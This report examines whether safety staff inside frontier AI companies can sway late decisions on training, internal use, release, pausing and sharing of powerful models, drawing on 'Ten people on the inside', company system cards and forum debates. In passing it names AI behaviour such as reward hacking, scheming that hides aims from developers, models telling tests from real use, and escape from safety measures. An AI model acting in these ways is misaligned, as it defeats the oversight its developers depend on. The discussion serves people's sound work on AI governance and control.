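# Placing safety staff inside AI companies for decisions made just before transformative AI

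## Background: AI companies, their safety staff and the reasons people join

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. All three employ safety staff, who work to reduce the risks of the company's own models through alignment research, testing, security, safeguards or policy.

Some people take these jobs because they expect that, shortly before or during the arrival of far more powerful AI, the company will have to choose whether to train, use, release, pause or share a dangerous system. They want to be on the staff when it does. This report calls such a choice a late decision. Their plan depends on the hope that a concerned insider can improve the decision. A concerned insider is any employee, on a safety team or not, who gives great weight to catastrophic risk and would act on it at work.

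### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, the model learns from a vast body of data. Post-training then refines it for particular tasks and shapes how it behaves towards users. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 30 contributors, capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although more computing power for pretraining still helps.

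The next stage is internal use, in which the company runs the model itself, for instance to do AI research, before or instead of releasing it. The last stage is release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, similarly divides the stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how the stages fit together. In April 2026 the company published a system card for the model, which is a report on its abilities and the tests it went through. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic pretrained the model on public web data, other datasets and text generated by other models, then put it through substantial post-training. Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. Staff worried that it might damage the company's own computer infrastructure, so for the first time they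 held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and internal use of an early version began on 24 February.

Testing also showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work only. The system card is dated 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. People at the company chose to hold the model back. Anthropic adds in a footnote that its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and protections a model needs before the next step, did not require this.

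The stages are less tidy than this outline suggests. A release can be partial, as in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes one model released under two names, one for all users, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and one for approved organisations. Training also involves decision points. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Internal use can matter more than release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. Where the misalignment is already known, or appears only in certain contexts, the company considers its own internal use of its models more likely to cause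 catastrophic harm than customers' use.

### What safety staff do

Alignment researchers work directly on misalignment. While a model is in training, they watch for behaviour such as reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task. They also run large batches of simulated conversations to see how it acts when it has an opportunity to misbehave. Some study the computations inside the model, a field called interpretability. OpenAI's staff keep models in closed computing environments, called sandboxes, during the research stage and monitor them closely once internal use begins.

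Other staff test for dangerous capabilities, mainly in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They often use a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. In the same month, OpenAI found that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, as reported in *Path to Astra*. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

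A finding like that leads to work on safeguards, such as limits on who may use the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Someone has to decide how strict these safeguards should be. Anthropic set the classifiers on the general version of its September model cautiously, knowing that they would also block some harmless requests.

Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's protections. Policy staff write and apply the safety framework and deal with governments. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) includes all these kinds of work among the promising safety jobs, but warns of a conflict of interest in the policy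 roles, since companies help to shape the rules for themselves and their competitors.

Tests seldom settle a decision on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reliable testing before release is becoming harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. It also says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking weapons. Someone must judge what to do when results are inconclusive, and the argument for working inside the company depends heavily on such judgements.

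### Transformative AI and the fear of catastrophe

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating research. People worry most about automating AI research, because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human work. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

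Transformative AI could be dangerous partly because nobody has shown that present alignment methods will work on much more capable systems. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but wrote in the same passage that its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour in significantly more advanced models. People could also misuse a stolen or poorly guarded model to carry out attacks they could not manage alone. Competition makes both problems worse because it gives each company reason to move quickly, which leaves everyone less time to find solutions. OpenAI has quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution".

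The companies do not describe their current models as likely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Some experts reject the worry that future AI could cause a catastrophe. In a review revised in 2024, 80,000 Hours names Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a prominent sceptic. The case for joining a company to influence decisions made just before transformative AI is weak for anyone who shares this scepticism.

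### Why people take the jobs

The most direct reason to join is to do safety work that is useful now, whether or not a dramatic decision ever arrives. Staff inside a frontier company can have stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people who build the systems than researchers elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

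People also join in the hope of making a company's culture more careful, and to gain skills, contacts and a credential that will help them later, perhaps in government or at a nonprofit. The remaining reason is to be present for decisions made just before transformative AI. Most people who have this reason also have the others, which makes it hard to assess separately. A researcher whose daily work already justifies the job gives up almost nothing for the chance to influence those decisions, but someone who stays in a job with little safety value only for that chance needs it to be very valuable.

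In the original version of its review, from June 2023, the influential adviser 80,000 Hours listed three advantages of working at a leading lab. One was the chance to shape the lab's approach to governance, security and standards. But below the list, 80,000 Hours warned that most employees would probably not sway many specific decisions unless they were very senior or likely to become so, though a good employee could become part of the organisation's "conscience".

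80,000 Hours rewrote the review substantially in August 2024, after a year in which OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the power struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff resigned. The new version no longer listed the chance to shape the lab's approach as an advantage. It cautioned instead, as the current version still does, that the wish to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways.

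The current review says roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk are often very good opportunities. But it says the great majority of jobs mainly speed up progress towards transformative AI, and it advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. Both versions of the review give the overall recommendation "it's complicated".

Parts of the review are out of date. Its description of the companies dates from summer 2024, and its claim that post-training is less likely than larger-scale training to speed up transformative AI looks weaker now that so much improvement comes from post-training. Its reading list is newer and includes Carlsmith's essay and the post "Ten people on the inside".

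80,000 Hours' more recent page, *What should you do next?*, tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". This is a reason to use influence early, which is in tension with a plan to save it for later. The page then gives three examples from OpenAI, only one of which is about people who stayed. In that example, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are about former employees Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group.

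Opinion outside 80,000 Hours is also divided. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that people can influence decisions far more from inside a company than from outside, and that if a concerned candidate declines a job, someone equally able who cares less about the risk will take it. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives the opposite advice, arguing that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than humans and that one more researcher will not much improve the odds. These positions are partly compatible, because an insider may have many times an outsider's influence and still have very little. Halberstadt's comparison therefore does not settle how many decisions an ordinary employee can change at all, a question 80,000 Hours raised in 2023.

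### Formal authority and informal influence

The answer depends on what kind of power the employee has. One kind is informal influence, the power to change a decision through trust, expertise or numbers, without a right to decide. Suppose a finance director sets the date for an office to switch to new payroll software. A clerk who has run the payroll for eleven years tells the director that the software miscalculates overtime, and brings a stack of wrong payslips to prove it. The director postpones the switch. The clerk had no right to postpone it, but the director listened because the clerk had evidence and had been right before.

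Now suppose the office requires the clerk's signature on every payroll change. The clerk then has formal authority, a right written into a role or rule to approve, delay or block a decision, and can hold up the switch even if the director thinks the worry is silly. Without that authority, a new director who has never met the clerk may not listen, and a director in a hurry may not ask. The signature rule lets the clerk block the change in either case, unless someone senior changes the rule.

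Company rules and boards give formal authority to only a few people at a frontier company, so most safety staff have to rely on persuasion. 80,000 Hours advises them to spend nearly all of their time doing their job well, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer, and to choose carefully which issues to fight over. It also warns that clumsy arguments can do harm by convincing colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

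## The argument that a few late decisions matter most

A concerned insider who will probably never sway an ordinary decision might still do a great deal of good by swaying one very important decision. People who take jobs in this hope usually give only part of the reasoning behind it. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. A few late decisions will carry much of the risk from transformative AI.
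2. When those decisions come, people outside the company will have too little time and information to affect them.
3. People who are present can change the outcome.
4. Nobody can get into such a position at short notice.
5. Concerned people should therefore join early and wait.

The last premise is advice that depends on all the others. Staff gain nothing by waiting for late decisions if they cannot change them, and nobody needs to join years ahead if outsiders can get in once the danger is obvious.

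### How much of the risk turns on a few decisions

In his essay *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, described research as a way to prepare for a few decisive moments. Research builds assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insight and advisers whom powerful people trust. When a chief executive, a general or a head of state later makes a decision, these assets help that person to make it well. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written findings.

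Dafoe's main example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to think ahead. But when governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on a handful of people and on details that nobody could have planned for in 1913. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Bush and Oppenheimer. Groves almost stopped it, and Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that experts should build up competence and credibility in advance, so that they are "in position" when the time comes and have trusted access to people in power.

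Governments made those decisions. The lesson applies to a company only if the company will have control over the danger at an identifiable moment. That is plausible if a single lab might start a process of recursive self-improvement that ends in a system far more capable than any human. Someone would then have to approve the training run or allow the model to do AI research, and a refusal might avert the disaster. Dafoe accepted that the more one expects such a scenario, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build such a system.

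The same essay contains a serious objection, which is that AI may turn out to be more like electricity or the combustion engine, which changed society through millions of separate uses. The combustion engine brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and no single group could have prevented them by using better judgement. Dafoe called such dangers structural risks. If most of the risk from AI is structural, a person waiting at one company for one decision is poorly placed to reduce it.

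Competition also weakens the premise. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people building AI in the United States increasingly agree that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. A company that stops by itself may change only who builds the dangerous system and when.

There is some evidence that one company's choice can still matter to the whole field. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written about OpenAI's release of o1, an early reasoning model. He had heard from a source he considered credible that OpenAI's employees believed other leading companies had already made similar advances. The others were well behind, so the release sped them up much more than OpenAI expected. If this second-hand account is right, it supports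 the claim that such decisions matter, but it also gives some reason to doubt that insiders will judge them well.

### What outsiders will know, and when

Companies often use a model themselves before anyone else knows much about it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern internal use, found mounting evidence that they sometimes run systems for a long time before releasing them. It also argued that companies may have strong commercial and strategic reasons never to release their most advanced systems. A company could use such a system for its own AI research.

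Governments have few ways to find out how AI companies use their systems internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. When an AI system stays inside the company, the company chooses whether to disclose anything about it. It could therefore make a late decision about internal use before any official, journalist or outside researcher knew the decision was being considered.

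But this is true under present rules, and governments can change them. Chemical plants, nuclear facilities and aircraft makers already face strict controls on dangerous products that have not reached the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that, on some interpretations, existing laws may already cover internal use of AI. If a late decision is several years away, the law will probably change before then, perhaps in favour of outsiders.

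Companies can also give selected outsiders access to their models. Greenblatt became a contractor at Anthropic to get the same model access as an employee for an experiment on scheming, which is when a model hides its real aims from its developers. He remained bound by confidentiality. The arrangement gave him knowledge of a model, but there is no sign that it gave him a say in what the company did with it, and someone would need both to influence a late decision.

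Insiders may know less than the argument assumes. The forum post mentioned earlier, which advises software engineers never to work at a frontier lab, predicts that companies will reserve key information for senior researchers and restrict access further as the stakes rise. Insiders do know more than outsiders today, but that advantage could shrink for junior staff, who might learn of a late decision only a little sooner than the public.

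### Ten people on the inside

Dafoe himself left the Centre for the Governance of AI for Google DeepMind, where he now directs work on frontier safety and governance. He was already informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, but he told 80,000 Hours that as an employee he could better understand the decisions they faced and advise many other decision makers as well. He thinks that in pivotal moments of history a great deal has depended on who was in the room and which ideas they brought.

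He is also wary of overstating this. In the same interview he said that a social system can resist an effort with equal force, and that military and economic competition can make groups adopt a technology they would rather avoid. His own route is unusual, since few new employees join as advisers to the founders.

The best-known case for ordinary staff is more modest, and it begins from a gloomy view of the company. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, published *Ten people on the inside*, which sorts the situations an AI developer might be in by how much care it takes over misalignment:

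- In the "safety case" regime, the developer is so cautious that if every developer behaved the same way, the overall risk would be minimal. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent if the model is trying fairly hard to defeat the safety measures. He thinks competition will probably prevent companies from meeting this standard.
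- A "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the risk but is in such a hurry that it cannot put protections in place carefully or lean towards caution.
- A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an "existential war", the developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as a takeover by AI, so it has reason to act far more aggressively.

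Shlegeris describes one version of the rushed unreasonable developer in which ten people at the company are deeply worried about misalignment. The company sometimes talks about AI risk in general but does not take misalignment seriously. He imagines the company as a "do-ocracy", where people who take on a task are fairly free to decide how to do it. The ten therefore have some room to act, but they have little political capital and must be careful. Their position is safe only while letting them continue is easier for the company than firing them.

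The ten safety staff must use measures that need little computing power, because the company will not give them much; Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3 per cent of the company's total. The measures must also require almost no effort from other teams, because the company will roll back any precaution that makes another team's work harder. Any method that affects other people's work therefore has to be very simple, and the ten can use a complicated one only if they handle the complications within their own team.

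Within these limits, the ten have the same broad options as a responsible company. They can gather concrete evidence of danger to make others more willing to act, add safeguards that make escape or other serious harm less likely, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model they would be comfortable relying on. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk from the company if they were very thoughtful, and that ten such people are much better than none.

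He also expects far more concerned people outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to prepare research that the ten can use. If one careless company leads the field, more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize this research over making their own systems safer. If several careless companies are equally advanced, the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for general use to people elsewhere.

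The scenario supports having concerned people on the staff, but it supports the larger argument less than its reputation suggests. The ten staff members never persuade the company to cancel a training run or hold back a release. They accept the company's main choices and make them somewhat less dangerous. Only the evidence they gather could directly affect a late decision, and only if someone with authority is willing to look at it.

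### The dispute over what the ten could do

In a reply to *Ten people on the inside*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of concerned staff at such a company. He also had the impression that very few safety staff had left leading labs in protest at poor safety policies, and that none of those few had seen staying as a viable option. Others disputed his account of these departures, and one counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

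Part of the dispute was about how much of a company's computing power a safety team of ten would get. Greenblatt, who had argued for 3 per cent, started from headcount. Ten people among about a thousand researchers would get 1 per cent, and he raised that estimate because many of their requests would be easy to justify on other grounds too. Rohin Shah, drawing on experience at Google, also started from 1 per cent but lowered it to perhaps 0.3. He reasoned that a safety team uses less computing power than the teams building stronger models, and that the company would consider its work less useful. But he did not think the number mattered much, since a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

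Shah's larger objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" the staff could do without making other people's work harder. Production systems are complicated, and even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. He allowed for an exception in checking the company's own use of its models after the fact, which would burden some teams, though probably to a manageable degree. He also doubted that the company would happen to employ the right ten people. He thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, and a reply conceded that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which are uncommon in the field.

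Another commenter described how the company might shut the ten out altogether. It could keep information from passing between teams, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublemakers and stop hiring them. AI might also do so much of the work that a small trusted group could run the main project in secret. Shah thought teams could end up without each other's information even if nobody intended it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless someone works to prevent that.

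These objections rest on experience of large companies, and the scenario is a guess about a future one, so neither side can settle the matter. The objections do show that, besides a job and good intentions, the ten need the right skills and a company managed loosely enough not to interfere with their work.

Shlegeris said in the comments that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He said this reasoning does not apply to Anthropic, where many others would put reasonable protections in place anyway. His advice is hard to reconcile with the usual reasons for choosing an employer, since it implies that one more concerned person adds most at a careless company, where that person is also likely to have the least say.

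In June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thought it reasonably likely that a few employees would be an important source of safety by applying techniques that require little sacrifice from the company. But he was "less into this theory of change" than before, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. This shift brings him closer to the original hope of changing what companies decide, though he also expects much of the pressure to come from elsewhere.

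### Whether presence changes decisions

Greenblatt doubted that normal employees at Anthropic could have much influence on a high-stakes choice by pressuring the leadership, but he thought that empirical evidence could change the leaders' minds. This version of the third premise is more limited and more believable. It implies that someone who can run a decisive experiment would be more useful than someone who has only a strong conviction.

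However, evidence has to reach someone who can put it together. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical company where nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, but recognising the risk requires knowing three separate facts. Managers could give each fact to a different team and make sure the teams seldom talk. Everyone would then behave responsibly given what they knew, but the company would still take the risk. The example explains how a company could employ many concerned people and still act as if it employed none.

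Company leaders who understand the risks may still go ahead. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is one person's account. If it is accurate, the people with the most power over late decisions are already worried, and adding more worried people below them would not remove the pressure to continue.

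The forum post against working at labs makes the strongest version of this argument. Its author finds it "straightforwardly true" that nobody entering the field now could be in a position to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a lab. To steer the company, a newcomer would have to win an influential position, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, push the organisation against its economic interests and then survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. The author believes concerned people have already tried this and "the incentives won".

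One commenter called this selective fatalism. He argued that a newcomer does not need to steer the company to make a difference, because if the labs have even a 20 per cent chance of building aligned superintelligence, one person who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have done something extraordinary.

Another commenter thought 20 per cent far too high, but accepted it for the sake of argument and supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem. If the two efforts are independent and one success is enough, adding 0.01 percentage points to the lab's chance helps only in the 20 per cent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it is worth 0.002 points overall. Lowering the nonprofits' chance hurts in the 80 per cent of cases where the lab fails, so a loss of 0.0025 points would cancel the gain (0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002). A new employee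 might cause such a loss by helping the lab to move faster, which would leave the nonprofits less time. The first commenter replied that one could construct such numbers, but they were not realistic.

Neither commenter had any way of measuring changes this small. The appeal to tiny shifts does show that an insider can be worth having without transforming the company. But it also makes the insider's value almost impossible to check, because nobody could observe a rise from 20 to 20.01 per cent or tell it from a fall of the same size. The post's denial concerns only slowing the race to superhuman AI. An insider who failed to do that might still achieve something smaller, such as a two-week delay to finish a test.

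### Arriving in time, and waiting

The case for joining early is that trust and knowledge take time to build. Dafoe expected any detailed plan written many years ahead to fail, so he emphasized the slow work of gaining competence and credibility. If companies restrict access as the stakes rise, a person who applies once the danger is obvious may get a job that has little to do with the important decisions.

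That reasoning may also weaken the case for applying now, because if arriving early matters most, the best time may have passed. The forum post points out that some employees already say privately that they would raise the alarm over an imminent danger, and that a newcomer is unlikely ever to have better access than they do.

In an emergency, a company or government might want outside help quickly. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who help make the systems safe. The scenario shows that people who have thought hard about the subject find such a late arrival believable, though it isn't evidence that one would happen. The outsiders in the story come in as part of a government-led reorganization, and their job is to make it succeed. Expertise gained elsewhere might well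 be enough for that work, but it might be less useful to someone who hopes to influence the choice to slow down in the first place.

The remaining advice is to wait. Waiting is appealing because of its option value, which is the extra value, beyond that of acting now, of being able to act later when more is known. Nobody can say today which decision will be dangerous or what the right answer will be, but an employee who is already at the company can respond to whatever comes up.

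But an option is worth something only if its holder uses it in time. The forum post makes this point about whistleblowing, meaning a warning to the authorities or the public about wrongdoing at work. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because the company will then move that person away from sensitive work, even if the law forbids dismissal, so there is always a reason to wait for a clearer case. The author doubts that a clear case will come, since the danger may build up with no single tipping point, and evidence that alarms an expert may not alarm a politician. Someone saving up goodwill to object at a decisive meeting inside the company faces the same problem. They have to recognise the meeting when it comes, and still have their job and their colleagues' trust by then. Waiting has other drawbacks too, including the loss of whatever good the person could have done elsewhere.

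### Two rival views

Many people who want concerned staff inside companies think insiders help mainly through steady daily work, and do not believe that a few late decisions matter most. A company can choose a safeguard only if somebody has already built it, and somebody has to run the test that reveals a problem before the company can respond to the warning. *Ten people on the inside* fits this view well, for the reasons given above.

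If the daily-work view is right, we would expect safety staff to have visibly affected the tests, monitoring and protections that a company uses routinely, including when no major decision is pending. We would also expect companies to readily adopt measures that demand little of them and seldom adopt demanding ones. When a hard choice comes, the staff should contribute mostly evidence and tools they prepared earlier, and an employee who left the month before should have had most of the same effect as one who stayed.

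The other rival view is that outside pressure from competitors, governments, customers and the public decides the outcome. Shlegeris now thinks it reasonably likely that much of the reduction in risk will come from companies "being constrained by groups who have very different beliefs and priorities" from his own. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. They would have less need to ask if they could stop safely on their own. A plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise relies on a deal between the major powers and a slowdown that each side can verify.

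The time at stake also favours this view. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt ranks responses by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, and US government action one to three years. A leading company acting alone could use only its lead over its rivals, which he puts at two to nine months. Where a company barely supports the work, a small inside team has to reduce the risk with limited computing power. These figures are planning assumptions, but they imply that even fully persuading one company would gain much less time than a treaty.

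If outside pressure determines what AI companies do, companies facing the same rivals and rules should behave alike, however many concerned people they employ. Their decisions should change after a new law, a public scandal or a competitor's move, but not when staff become more worried without any such event. A pause that begins after an incident should end once it becomes expensive, even if the safety staff want it to continue.

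If the argument from late decisions is right, there should be cases in which a company was about to take a dangerous step, employees objected in the days or weeks before, and the company did something else without being forced to from outside. The employees who made the difference should mostly be long-serving ones whom the leadership already trusted. If recent hires or outside advisers were just as effective, the case for joining early and waiting would be much weaker.

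Many real events will fit more than one of these accounts. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its framework did not require it, which looks like a late decision that went well. The choice also followed from months of routine testing, and the company had reason to fear how governments and the public would react if criminals misused the model. Telling the accounts apart requires knowing what the company had already planned, who objected and when, and whether the outside pressure was already there. Companies seldom publish any of this. If an insider quietly talks a company out of a bad idea, there may be no public trace of it, so a shortage of known successes is only weak evidence that such successes do not happen.

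## Which decisions are meant and who takes them

Late decisions at a frontier company fall into six kinds, and a concerned insider's chances to influence them differ greatly. For example, a company can discuss a release at a board meeting, but it doesn't hold a meeting each time an engineer gives a model another task. The time spans in the table are rough because companies rarely publish when they made a decision.

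| Decision | Who usually decides | What they need to know | How long the choice stays open | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Research leaders and top executives | What the model will probably be able to do, and whether its computing environment will contain it | Until the start, then again at each check during training | Largely. Staff can stop the run and lock up the weights, but lose the computing time already spent |
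| Using a model internally | Research leaders, after a review by safety staff | How the model behaves with real tools and real access | Hours to weeks after the model first works well | Partly. Staff can cut off access but may not find everything the model changed |
| Letting AI do the company's research | Many managers, through budgets and permissions | How much AI speeds up progress, and whether people can still check its work | Months, with no clear deadline | In principle, but less easily as teams come to depend on it |
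| Releasing a model | The chief executive and senior leaders, sometimes the board | The model's dangerous abilities, the strength of the safeguards, what rivals already offer | Usually weeks, between the first tests and the launch | Yes for a model on the company's own servers, no for published weights |
| Pausing | The chief executive, sometimes the board or a government | What the extra time would achieve, and whether rivals will carry on | Always, though a late pause may achieve little | Yes, very easily |
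| Sharing weights, findings or safety methods | Executives, lawyers and security staff, sometimes a government | Who will receive the material and how well they will protect it | Days for an urgent warning, years for a method | No. The recipient keeps what it has learned or copied |

### From training to release

People deciding whether to start a training run have the least evidence, because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet and have to extrapolate from smaller or earlier ones. But they can change their minds, since staff can inspect saved versions of the model during the run. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would make companies face this decision repeatedly. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" for now.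 These are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and had built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system helps only if the person on duty has permission to use it and expects no punishment for a false alarm.

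A company gets better information about a model once staff begin to use it, but by then it has already decided to let them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Finding out what a model has already done can take much longer than cutting off its access, especially if other systems now rely on code it wrote.

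Handing a company's research over to AI seldom looks like a decision, because it happens in small steps. One manager lets a team run more AI agents, and another stops asking people to read every change to the code. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its model Claude speeds up the company's work. A company could reverse each step, but by the time it tried, it might have too few people who understood the work well enough to take it back.

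Release is the most formal of the six decisions. Companies test the model, write a system card and often set a launch date, so anyone who objects knows when to speak. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also withdraw it, but that doesn't undo the harm users have already done with it, and competitors still know that such a model is possible.

### Pausing and sharing

A "pause" can mean stopping a training run, suspending internal use, or holding back a release while research continues. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's late November pause applies to the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause doesn't necessarily slow the company's own use of AI for research, so anyone who joins a company hoping to bring about a pause should ask which activity it would stop.

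A pause is also easy to end. Staff who persuade a company to pause may have to win the same argument again a month later, when decision-makers are less patient, whereas persuading a company not to publish a model's weights prevents something that can't be undone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are large. He proposes speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

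The risk of sharing depends on what a company shares. Model weights are the most dangerous, since a recipient can copy them and train away the safeguards. Safety methods are usually the least dangerous, because everyone gains if a rival monitors its models better. OpenAI plans to develop common standards with other labs whether or not governments support the effort.

Findings are harder to classify. Anthropic allowed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the redactions left the public with little means of checking METR's conclusions. Someone at the company had to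 weigh these two considerations, and an insider with good judgement could plausibly affect a choice like that.

### Formal authority at Anthropic

Anthropic has put more of its decision-making in writing than most companies. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about the development and release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

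The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk, but wants to go ahead, and a major part of its reasoning is that rivals' models would create much of that risk anyway. A decision to continue despite serious danger might well rest on this argument, so the exception could matter more than its place in the policy suggests.

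Other employees have no veto, but they receive information and protection. They may report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. Until July, Anthropic had to give the complete version to all staff with regular clearance, but it limited access because some of the material had become very sensitive and the company was growing. This change fits the forum post against working at labs, which predicted that companies would restrict information as the stakes rose.

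The Trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The filing also describes a special class of shares that gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Trading began on 19 November (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*), and critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety. New shareholders can sell their shares and push the price down, but under this arrangement they cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the board.

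The Trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, forum user loops (2026) examined the company's charter as it stood shortly before the listing. The Trust controlled four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant, so each side had three directors and the chief executive had the casting vote.

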